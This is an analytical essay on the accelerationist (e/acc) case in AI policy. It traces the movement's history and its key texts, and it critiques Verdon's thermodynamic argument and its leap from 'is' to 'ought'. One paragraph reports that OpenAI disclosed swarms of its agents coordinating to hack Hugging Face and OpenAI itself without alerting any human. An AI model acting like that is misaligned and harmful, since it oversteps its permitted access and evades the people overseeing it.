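# The accelerationist case for diversity, competition and growth in AI policy

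## What do accelerationists argue, and where did the argument come from?

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological and economic change. The word has had several meanings, some hostile to capitalism, but in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) it now usually refers to a pro-market position. Its supporters want developers to build AI quickly and many competing groups to have it. They oppose most prior restraints, meaning rules that a developer must satisfy before building or releasing a system. The best-known supporters belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement that the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon and a few online acquaintances started in 2022.

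The case for the policy has three premises:

1. Life, intelligence, markets and technology all belong to one physical trend, in which matter becomes better at capturing free energy (the part of a system's energy that can do work) and using it up.
2. Where many people try different things and compete, they find good solutions that a central authority would miss.
3. Economic growth is the source of human welfare, and technology is the only source of growth that does not run out.

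These premises support policy recommendations only when combined with further claims. The physical premise requires the claim that people ought to go along with the trend, or that they cannot stop it and will only lose by trying. The second requires the claims that AI regulators resemble central planners and that a society can tolerate the errors that come with trial and error in AI. The third requires the judgement that AI will add so much to growth that the losses from delay would outweigh any harm from haste. Much of the dispute is about these added claims rather than the premises.

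The premises are logically independent. Someone who thinks the physics is nonsense can still believe that markets discover things well, or that growth has made people healthier and richer. The premises also support different parts of the policy. The physics and growth premises support building AI quickly, and would do so just as much if a single company or government did all the building. Only the market premise gives a reason to have many builders. Without it, the argument would support fast AI development even in a few hands, which is close to the outcome Verdon says he fears most.

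### Where the word and the movement came from

The word "accelerationist" comes from Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), where the Accelerationists are revolutionaries who want to lift their society through technology, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*. The critic Benjamin Noys borrowed the word in a 2010 book and used it disapprovingly to describe some French philosophers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. Karl Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. In Noys's reading, summarised by the art journal e-flux, these philosophers replied that the way past the barrier was to drive capitalism harder until it broke.

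The British philosopher Nick Land gave the idea its pro-capitalist turn. At Warwick University in the 1990s, he and Sadie Plant were the central figures of a group that called itself the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. In 1994 he presented his text "Meltdown" at a Warwick festival. Il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026) describes the text as a delirious mixture of cyberpunk fiction and French theory. Land treated markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, which he called techno-capital. Looking back in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he refused to separate the destruction of capitalism from its intensification, because he thought capital constantly overturns itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. He later became a leading neoreactionary, part of a circle of writers who reject liberal democracy.

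A left-wing version followed in May 2013, when two young British intellectuals, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" on the website Critical Legal Thinking, according to Henkin's *Accelerationism and Acceleration*. They wanted to take over the technology capitalism had produced and use it to get beyond capitalism. According to e-flux's *Notes on Blacceleration*, they argued that Land confused speed with acceleration, because capitalism moves fast but only within limits that never change.

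Little of the left-wing movement survives. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) found that some violent far-right attackers use the word "accelerationism" for their aim of provoking social conflict, a usage that has no bearing on AI policy. Noys also found the word in use at the upper levels of the corporate world, where he placed e/acc and its borrowings from Land and science fiction.

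By Verdon's account, e/acc began while he was working on secret projects at Google X, the company's research laboratory, and felt that he could not speak freely. During the isolation of the Covid pandemic he opened an anonymous Twitter account under the name Beff Jezos, a play on the founder of Amazon, partly, he says, so that anyone curious about him would look at the wrong company. He and other pseudonymous users talked for hours in Twitter's audio rooms and wrote up their notes after one long session. He announced the movement in May 2022. Nadia Asparouhova reports in *Tech Strikes Back*, an early and fairly sympathetic history published in The New Atlantis, that Verdon admits the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members now work on or fund AI safety.

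The founding texts began appearing on the newsletter platform Substack in July 2022. Over the next year several prominent investors adopted the label, including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Andreessen published his own manifesto in October 2023. That December, Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos, who had about 67,000 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt.

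Veterans of the earlier movement were unimpressed by e/acc. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), one of them called it a centrist accelerationism and gleefully quoted a post in which Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan.

### The *Notes* and the *Manifesto*

Most of the argument appears in two texts from these years, which have different starting points. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a list of points, which the text describes as quickly put together, by Verdon, writing as Beff, and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord. It starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to settle into states with a history of absorbing work and giving it off as heat. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy. He treats evolution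 as a special case of this principle and intelligence as a faster one. He describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards whatever is useful to civilisation. A footnote credits the idea about capitalism to Land.

The second half of the *Notes* argues against control from above. The key term is variance, the spread of differences within a population of organisms, firms or ideas. Verdon cites a theorem from genetics that a more varied population adapts faster. He argues that planners' models are too simple for a chaotic society, that information decays on its way up the hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the person at the top corrupts the whole system. He adds that planners suppress variance to make society easier to steer, which leaves society less able to adapt. He therefore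 thinks governments should let the free market find uses for new technologies. He objects to "over-regulating" but does not say which rules for AI, if any, he would keep.

The *Notes* also take a position on humanity's future that many later supporters of fast AI do not share. Verdon has no particular allegiance to biological life and expects minds to move to other hardware in order to spread to the stars. He reassures readers who fear a future of clever machines with no inner experience, arguing that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious minds in evolutionary competition. He gives no evidence for this claim, which depends on consciousness being useful for survival. The *Notes* simply assume that consciousness arises once intelligence passes a certain scale.

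*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues from growth and hardly mentions thermodynamics. Andreessen says growth can come from population, natural resources or technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He argues that markets are the best way to organise it, because knowledge of what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central office can gather it. He also sees AI as a universal problem solver, and from this he draws his most extreme conclusion, that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that deaths an unbuilt AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". That charge holds only if AI would have prevented those deaths without causing as many others, and he estimates neither number.

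Andreessen's *Manifesto* lists "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, among its enemy ideas, along with "risk management" and "trust and safety". It describes these ideas as part of a long campaign to demoralise society, but does not answer the argument behind existential risk. Andreessen had attempted a reply earlier in 2023, in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where he called such fears overblown.

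Andreessen names both Verdon's pseudonym and Land among the "patron saints" of his outlook, and he adopts Land's idea of a techno-capital machine. But he says the machine works for people, who will always be its masters. That is hard to reconcile with Land's views, and with Verdon's indifference to whether future minds are human.

### What Verdon argues now

The fullest recent statement of the position of Verdon, the founder, is *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a long interview from July 2026 on the podcast Manifold. The interviewer, Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, agrees with most of what Verdon tells him, so the interview is a better guide to Verdon's views than to how well they withstand criticism.

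Verdon restates the physics and adds a measure of progress, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they capture and use. He prefers it to pleasure and pain, which he considers rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. He now puts the variety argument in terms from computer science: exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best option known so far). He says people who fear AI, whom he calls doomers, want to "kill variance" to feel in control, and that a society that did so would be left with only exploitation. Hsu replied that safety advocates would want as much variance as they could get, provided someone reduced the chance of the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can reduce that chance while keeping the variance, because breakthroughs also come from the extreme and unpredictable end of the range.

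His slogan is "accelerate or die", meaning that people, firms and countries that hold back will fade out, while those that press on will own the future. He also believes nobody can stop progress, but he campaigns for it because he thinks people can still choose how much needless suffering and oppression occurs on the way.

The interview devotes much more space to the distribution of power than the *Notes* did. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict the others' behaviour and so dominate them. He therefore wants capabilities to spread, above all through open source. For AI, that mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He would extend the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech to machine-generated text, and he wants an equivalent of the Second Amendment's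 right to bear arms for computing power. He opposes what he calls "singleton AI". A singleton usually means a single actor, human or AI, with no rival able to check it. Verdon uses the word more loosely, since he also imagines wars between countries that each have their own singleton.

Hsu and Verdon agree that trying to hold back dangerous AI would lead to tyranny. They argue that it would have to be held back everywhere, because a single country that kept going would win. That would require a world government, and whoever ran it would rule everyone else. They leave out a premise the argument needs, that rival governments could not restrain each other by treaty. Verdon adds it later in the conversation, when he says that the United States and China would both cheat on any agreement to pause. His objection to a pause therefore depends on whether each side could verify what the other was doing.

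He used to favour pure decentralisation, but his view of regulation has shifted a little and he now thinks some balance is right. He argues that little information reaches the top of any hierarchy, so the top should issue only a few broad commands, as when the US central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that AI may need some rules eventually, but thinks that for now "no regulation is best", until people understand how the technology works. Safety advocates agree that people don't yet understand it, but conclude that developers should go slower.

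He was also reassuring about current AI models, which he told Hsu have little or no interest in their own survival. By late September, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, OpenAI had disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human. This doesn't show that the agents wished to survive, but it suggests that AI agents can do damage without such a wish.

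Verdon says in the interview that he created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing caution, whatever his own views, to shift opinion and then policy. He also has an interest in the outcome as the founder of Extropic, a company developing new chips for AI. Andreessen has one as an investor. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. That may explain why the ideas caught on among founders and investors, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

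### The camps

Opponents often describe accelerationists as more uniform and more extreme than they are. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* wrote that accelerationists reject any regulation of AI and look forward to a future of mostly machine intelligence. The claim about machine intelligence fits Verdon fairly well. But he and Bayeslord have repeatedly said they support alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Asparouhova also cites an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right.

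At least four groups now make the case for speed. The e/acc founders base it on physics. Market libertarians need only the second and third premises, and Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the *Manifesto* as faith in technology combined with a "libertarian-ish" dislike of regulation. The "tech right" adds nationalism, and wants the United States to dominate AI and stay ahead of China. Texas Public Radio lists David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, among its leading figures, along with Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Andreessen belongs to both the libertarian and tech-right groups, since the *Manifesto* also has a passage on the need for a technologically strong America. The fourth group supports defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency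 network Ethereum, proposed in late 2023. It calls for speeding up the technologies that protect people and spread power, and being careful with the rest.

These groups can want opposite things. American dominance means a large gap in capability between the United States and other countries. Verdon calls such a gap the greatest danger, although he also says he is aligned with the Trump administration and likes its AI policy so far.

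The debate of September 2026 further blurred the lines between the camps. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberate limits on how fast frontier AI develops. *保安全还是保速度* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as supporters of Amodei. All four lead frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The article's list of doubters includes Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun does not deny that AI has safety problems, but he is sceptical of catastrophe and worries that safety talk will lead to restrictions on open models. Two months before the debate, Verdon had praised Elon Musk, the head of xAI, for preaching "e/acc gospel", but Musk said that Amodei was right.

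### The opponents

Accelerationism's critics are a varied group, though the press often describes the dispute as one between accelerationists and effective altruists, as Brühl did for German readers that month in *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen*. AI safety researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, fear that AI systems will escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. Effective altruists, whose movement began with a focus on global poverty, share much of that concern, and many now fund safety research. The two groups overlap, and Verdon's term "doomers" covers both.

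AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, object to talk of extinction almost as much as accelerationists do. They want attention on present harms, such as biased hiring systems and mass surveillance, and on the power of large technology companies, which also worries Verdon. On the populist right, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson attack the industry over jobs, child safety and its political influence. Bannon appeared in Washington in September 2026 with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, and both called for restrictions. Sanders wants an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants a slower pace, a national regulator and no Chinese access to American AI. Others see AI as a "normal technology", powerful but comparable with earlier ones, and reject both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

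The safety advocates' proposal is narrower than "deceleration" suggests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that a slowdown would apply to building more powerful models. People could keep using the existing ones, and researchers could keep finding uses for them in medicine and science. If so, Andreessen can count against delay only the lives that a stronger model would have saved and today's models cannot. Rodriguez also explains why companies do not slow down on their own, even when their leaders say they would like to. A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals that week to win customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first.

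## Is technology the continuation of a thermodynamic trend?

E/acc differs from older arguments for growth in its physical premise, which Verdon, building on Jeremy England's work, presents as a result of physics. The argument moves from the second law of thermodynamics to a theorem about the paths that molecules take, then to a hypothesis about matter with an outside energy supply, and finally to companies and civilisations. Its early steps are sound, but the later ones need assumptions that the theorems don't contain.

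### Why life does not break the second law

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. Air molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways when spread evenly through a room than when packed into one corner, so air spreads out and never gathers in the corner by itself. The second law generalises this to any isolated system, meaning one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. The total entropy of such a system does not fall, apart from tiny, brief fluctuations.

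Free energy can be lost, even though total energy is conserved. A bowl of hot soup in a cold kitchen has free energy, because an engine could run on the difference in temperature. Once the soup has cooled, all the energy is still in the kitchen, but no engine can get work out of it. Physicists call this loss dissipation.

A living cell is far more ordered than the food it grew from, but this doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because the cell is not isolated. It takes in free energy and gives off heat and waste, which adds more entropy to its surroundings than the cell loses. Erwin Schrödinger gave roughly this explanation in 1944. The Earth does the same on a larger scale. It receives visible light from the hot sun and sends the energy back into space as infrared radiation, which has about twenty photons for each one that arrived and much more entropy.

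Some lifeless things also stay ordered in this way. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) gives typhoons and the rolling cells in a heated liquid as examples of dissipative structures, which are patterns that last only while energy flows through them. A crystal, by contrast, stays ordered without a flow of energy.

Life is therefore consistent with the second law, but the law does not make life likely. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the sun, so it intercepts about as much sunlight, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life.

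### What the Crooks relation compares

Verdon's word "exponentially" goes back to a theorem that Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. It concerns matter in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, such as a molecule in water, and the exact path the matter takes from one arrangement to another:

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(heat released / kT)

P(path) is the probability that the matter follows the path, given where it starts. P(reversed path) is the probability that it retraces the path backwards while any outside force also runs in reverse. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of a random molecular jolt.

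The relation follows because the laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Reversal is always possible, and experimenters can sometimes see it. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (Brown and Sivak, 2019) describes experiments that ran a rotary motor from living cells backwards. It puts the driving force from one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, at about 20 kT. If a motor released all of that as heat in one step, the step would be about 485 million times more likely than its reversal.

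The Crooks relation compares a path with its own reversal, so it doesn't determine which of two different paths is likelier. A path that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times likelier than its reversal, since exp(10) is about 22,000. A path from the same starting point that releases only 5 kT is about 148 times likelier than its reversal, but it can still be likelier than the 10 kT path. For example, the 10 kT path might have one chance in a billion of happening and its reversal one in 22 trillion, while the 5 kT path has one chance in a thousand and its reversal one in 148,000. Both pairs satisfy the relation, and the 5 kT path is a million times likelier than the 10 kT path.

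A path that absorbs work is favoured over its own reversal, but not necessarily over completely different routes from the same starting point. A sheet of paper, for example, would release a great deal of heat by burning, but it can lie on a desk for decades because nothing, such as a lit match, has pushed it over the energy barrier. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh 2022), an introduction to England's work, includes this objection in a footnote and credits it to an anonymous referee.

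### The cost of making a copy

England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the Crooks relation from exact paths to broad conditions an observer could recognise, such as "one bacterium in a flask of broth" and "two bacteria in the flask". His result, also a theorem, is that the average entropy produced in going from condition I to condition II, measured in units of k, is at least the natural logarithm of P(I to II) / P(II to I). This minimum is higher for changes that are harder to undo.

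He then applied the inequality to self-replication, in a paper published in 2013. If g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ the rate at which a copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from, his bound is:

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g / δ)

Nobody has seen a bacterium turn back into the nutrients it grew from, so the preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) estimates how unlikely this is from an event that England took to be more likely. In that event, all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in the cell's proteins break spontaneously within one 20-minute division. *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat allowed by the resulting bound, which England considered remarkably efficient.

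England also compared RNA and DNA. For an RNA replicator that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, the minimum heat came to 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA has a half-life of about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, more than the reaction can supply. He thought this might help explain why RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

Even on England's reading, the bound only sets the minimum dissipation needed to make a copy. Brown and Sivak take it to mean that more dissipation allows faster growth, while greater durability and organisation lower the maximum rate. A replicator can still dissipate a lot and grow slowly if it wastes much of its energy.

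Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, showed that the bound fails in a more basic way. England had derived it for one replicator becoming two. Kolchinsky worked out the general case, in which a population of n replicators grows by one, and found that the same assumptions require:

entropy produced per copy, before any correction for crowding ≥ ln(g / δ) + ln(n)

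The left side is a finite number fixed by the replicator's chemistry, but the right side grows without limit as the population grows. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and no real replicator can both copy itself and fall back into its ingredients at steady rates per head.

A replicator helps to make the next one, so the exact reverse of copying, in which a replicator breaks down into its ingredients, also needs a second replicator to be present. In the simplest case, the rate of this reverse reaction rises with the square of the population. If single replicators often broke down unaided, the same reaction run the other way would build new ones without a parent faster than copying did, and they would no longer be replicators.

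Real organisms die and break down into waste, which is a different process from the reverse of copying. Kolchinsky put the death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula and got a minimum of 7.6 kT per copy, less than the energy from a single molecule of ATP. The bacterium dissipates about 330 billion kT, about 50 billion times that minimum.

For the RNA replicator, England used the rate of breakdown by water, which takes about four years per unit, in place of the rate of true reversal, which he assumed was slower. But when a by-product of copying is plentiful, experimenters have seen true reversal take as little as a minute per unit, so the rate he used can be too low.

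Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, had already objected that death cannot be treated as the reverse of birth. They added that a living thing gives off heat by staying alive, whether or not it divides. Kolchinsky used the same physics as England and did not dispute the general inequality, so only its use as a law of growth fails. The *Notes* rely on something like that law when they describe having more entities that use up free energy as "more optimal" thermodynamically.

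### Dissipative adaptation

England's next idea did not depend on replication. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two outcomes, II or III, is more likely for matter that starts in condition I while an outside force keeps doing work on it. This is the comparison between alternatives that the Crooks relation leaves open. To make it, they divided one Crooks-type equation by another and simplified the result. The logarithm of P(I to II) / P(I to III) then equals the sum of four differences between the outcomes:

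1. Entropy: an outcome is likelier if more microscopic arrangements count as that outcome.
2. Ease of return: an outcome is likelier if the matter could easily go back from it, because a low barrier is low in both directions.
3. Average heat: an outcome is likelier if the matter releases more heat on the way to it.
4. Fluctuations: an outcome is less likely if that heat varies a lot from one path to another.

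Dissipative adaptation is the hypothesis that the release of heat often determines which arrangement matter ends up in. Different arrangements of the same atoms absorb different amounts of work from the same force, much as a child's swing gains height only from pushes that match its rhythm. If a few arrangements are well tuned to the force, matter passing through them may absorb enough work to cross barriers that random jolts rarely overcome. If it then releases that energy as heat, the change is hard to reverse. The matter would seem to have adapted to its environment, even without reproduction or natural selection.

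Their simplest example is a particle in the middle of three positions in a row. An outside force raises and lowers the left-hand position and the barrier in front of it together, which keeps the chance of returning equal on both sides. The particle is then more likely to jump left, and each such jump releases heat. With a barrier of 10 kT, by their formula, the leftward jump is 148 times more likely than the rightward one at the best moment of the cycle, and about 27 times more likely on average. They call the arrangement a contrivance because they had to design it to hold the other factors equal. In a second example, with two barriers moving out of step, the heat output varies widely but the particle doesn't end up anywhere new.

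They acknowledge that the step from one particle to real matter is a plausibility argument. The argument is that a large collection of atoms has so many possible arrangements that some of them ought to work like the contrived example. The four-part formula also relies on simplifying assumptions and on what they call a heuristic step.

The tests so far are encouraging but small. Brian Miller, a critic, summarises several of the group's simulations in an exchange with England in the journal Inference. In one, particles formed and broke spring-like bonds while a force shook one particle at a fixed frequency, and the network tended to rearrange itself until it resonated with the force. In another, 25 chemical species under randomly chosen driving forces often settled into states in which those forces were extremely strong. Perunov and his co-authors also pointed to an experiment in which silver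 nanorods, assembling under coloured light, came to resonate at the light's frequency. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) extends the idea to quantum systems and cites an experimental check of this kind of relation in self-organising biological molecules.

Marsh reports a toy-chemistry simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which absorbing work drove lasting change, but the final states were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones. England accepts that this happens, and in the 2015 article that introduced the term dissipative adaptation, he compared such an outcome to a glass that has shattered rather than one that is still ringing.

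In his reply to Miller, England lists common misreadings of his equation. The equation doesn't mean that likely outcomes always have a history of absorbing a lot of work, just as the ordinary formula for equilibrium doesn't mean that water is always ice. It also doesn't give the rate at which the final state absorbs energy, because what matter absorbed on the way to that state can differ from what it absorbs afterwards. He writes that the thermodynamics shows only that dissipative adaptation is "permissible", and he describes the wider speculation about life as "much more a rallying cry than anything else".

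### From molecules to the universe

In the *Notes*, Verdon goes much further, claiming that dissipative adaptation shows the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it into more entropy. The exponential comes from the Crooks relation, where it compares a path with its own reversal, but Verdon uses it to compare one future with another. That comparison requires the other three terms in England's formula, which he leaves out. He also turns a statement about how matter reached its present state into a prediction about what it will keep doing, a misreading that England lists.

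England's equations also don't apply to the universe as a whole. They describe a system with an outside force doing work on it and surroundings that absorb its heat. A pond or a planet can fit that description, but nothing exists outside the universe to do the work. Life is also not the largest producer of entropy. By the standard formula, a black hole with the mass of the sun has about 10¹⁹ times the sun's entropy. If the future with the most entropy were the favoured one, a civilisation would do best to put its matter into a black hole.

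Verdon's extension of the principle to companies, states and capitalism is an analogy. Firms do compete for resources, and those that find uses for energy often grow. But nobody has worked out the probabilities that the formula would need for a firm, and England doubts that scientists will ever compute them accurately even for the formation of one living cell. There is also little reason to try. Even a cup of coffee releases about 10²⁵ kT as it cools, so any future for an economy would be astronomically hard to reverse, whether the economy builds data centres or burns down its forests. Irreversibility therefore doesn't help predict which will happen.

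Segal (2026), in *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life*, offers the most direct recent defence of the idea that dissipation selects what exists. Segal supplies the comparison that the Crooks relation lacks, between two different histories running forwards:

P(history 1) / P(history 2) ≈ exp((entropy produced in 1 − entropy produced in 2) / 2)

This would make the 10 kT path about 12 times likelier than the 5 kT path. Segal then compares a molecule that only speeds up its own formation with a replicator that improves as it evolves. The molecule multiplies exponentially, while the replicator's growth rate rises with time, so it multiplies faster than exponentially and eventually dissipates far more. Under the formula above, the odds in favour of the replicator grow doubly exponentially.

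The argument depends entirely on that formula, which Segal calls an ansatz, a form assumed as a starting point. The formula was inspired by the Crooks relation but doesn't follow from it, and it appears to give the wrong result for the sheet of paper. The model also assumes that fuel never runs out, as Segal acknowledges.

Segal proposes an experiment in which chemists would feed RNA building blocks and random sequences through a reactor and measure whether heat output grows faster than exponentially. Such growth would be a useful sign that evolution had begun, but the experiment can't test the ansatz, because any replicator whose growth rate keeps improving would show the same pattern, whether or not dissipation had made the replicator likely to appear.

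### Persistence and the Kardashev scale

Verdon still raises thermodynamics early in his case for acceleration. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate that had aired by April 2026, he and Buterin discussed it before reaching their main disagreement about AI. But his 2026 argument also relies on the British neuroscientist Karl Friston and on persistence, the idea that the things we find in the world are those that have been good at continuing to exist.

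Big Biology (2021), a podcast that interviewed Friston, summarises his free energy principle as the claim that, to keep existing, any system must make inferences about its environment and adjust its internal model of the world to resist entropy. Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity, which is easily confused with the physical quantity of the same name. The MIT Press Podcast's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2026) explains minimising Friston's quantity as avoiding inputs that conflict with what the system expects. On Friston's account, an organism does well by keeping this quantity low, whereas on Verdon's, a civilisation does well by capturing as much physical free energy as it can. The two claims are compatible, but Friston's does not support Verdon's.

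The claim about persistence is easier to defend than the claim about entropy, partly because it is nearly true by definition that the things still here are the ones that lasted. It gives some reason to expect things that model their surroundings well, and so perhaps intelligence, but less reason to expect growth, since a bacterial spore can survive for years while using almost no energy. England made a related point in his reply to Miller, that living things are good at harvesting energy but also at controlling its flow so that it doesn't break them apart.

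Verdon's measure of progress, the Kardashev scale, goes back to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted civilisations into those that use energy on the scale of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned this into a continuous formula, with P as the power a civilisation uses in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that number is about 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73. A Type I civilisation, with K = 1, would use 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach that level in a little over three centuries. Each doubling of energy use adds only 0.03 to K.

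Human energy use has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, and this is clear without the theory of dissipative adaptation. But the Kardashev scale measures how much energy people use, not what they get for it. If everyone replaced their old light bulbs with efficient ones and changed nothing else, K would fall slightly, though nobody would be worse off. Whether people should want K to rise is a separate, ethical question. Even if they should, K depends only on total power, so a world in which one company or machine controlled all the energy would score the same as one in which ten billion independent users consumed the same amount.

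### One replicator can take nearly everything

In his July 2026 interview with Hsu, Verdon faced the objection that a trend towards using more energy is not a trend towards diversity, because physics allows a single replicator to take nearly everything.

Perunov and his co-authors explain what it means to be well adapted using the example of two nearly identical microbes in a flask. One copies itself slightly faster because it has a better enzyme, and its descendants take over. If its advantage is 1 per cent per generation and the two start in equal numbers, it outnumbers the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 generations. The flask may use energy faster than before, but it has lost almost all its variety.

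Dissipating more energy can even make this sorting more exact. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (Kolchinsky, 2021) found that the free energy a replicator dissipates with each copy limits how small a difference in fitness natural selection can act on. When replicators dissipate little, a slightly inferior rival can survive alongside a better one. When they dissipate more, selection can drive rivals to extinction over smaller differences. In Segal's model, the replicator that keeps improving also ends up overwhelming its competitor.

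Nature does not always end up like the flask. Whales and plankton, another example from Perunov and his colleagues, flourish in the same ocean and depend on each other. They coexist because they live in different ways, not because the ocean dissipates more energy with both of them in it. Whether AI developers are more like whales and plankton or like two strains in a flask depends on how much they compete for the same customers, chips and data, and how far a small lead lets one of them pull ahead. Verdon evidently does not expect the trend to produce variety on its own, since he campaigns for open models.

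## If growth is a trend of nature, is it therefore good?

Even if the physics in the *Notes* were right, and matter did tend to form civilisations that capture more and more energy, people would still have to decide whether to help that happen. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but advises against it, saying it is the "will of the universe" for her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the ecosystem. The chemistry is correct, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

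The reader took the phrase from Beff, who wants e/acc to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. The podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, got a shorter version from him in December 2023. Verdon said that adaptation based on thermodynamics "got us here", that "that process is good and we should keep it going", and that this was the core thesis of the movement. In steps, the argument runs:

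1. A physical process of adaptation produced life, intelligence and civilisation.
2. That process is good.
3. So people should keep it going, and speed it up if they can.

Physics could at most establish step 1. Verdon's only support for step 2 is that the process produced us, which is a weak reason. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also cleared the way for mammals, and so for people, but that is no reason to want more asteroid impacts.

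### Hume, Spencer, Moore and Huxley

The philosopher David Hume noticed this kind of jump in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He said that moral writers begin with what is the case and then switch, without remark, to what ought to be the case, and he asked them to explain the step. An argument can get from one to the other only with a premise that already contains an "ought", such as "people ought to help along whatever process produced them", and that premise needs its own defence.

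Verdon could fairly reply that every ethical theory starts from assumptions it doesn't prove. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, don't derive the badness of suffering from physics either. But Verdon claims an advantage over them here. He told Hsu that e/acc works out what is good and moral "from first principles", and that its measure of progress comes from the equations of physics. If Hume is right, the equations can't supply that measure, and e/acc has to compete with other moral views on the same terms.

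The Victorians had a similar dispute. In *First Principles* (1862), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer described evolution as a single process in which matter gathers together, gives off motion and becomes more varied and better organised, in stars, species and societies alike. He traced it to the conservation of energy, which he called the "persistence of force". His politics were close to Verdon's too. He opposed state poor relief, state schools and most regulation, partly because he thought they interfered with people's adaptation to social life.

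Spencer saw that a trend needs a standard to judge it by. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that more evolved conduct is better because it makes life longer and fuller, but added that a longer life is good only if it holds more pleasure than pain. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used Spencer as a leading example of what he called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of defining "good" as some natural property such as "pleasant" or "more evolved". Moore complained that Spencer never made clear whether "more evolved" simply meant "better" or only tended to go with pleasure. He argued that "good" can't mean "more evolved", because we can sensibly ask whether something more evolved is good. If the two meant the same thing, that question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

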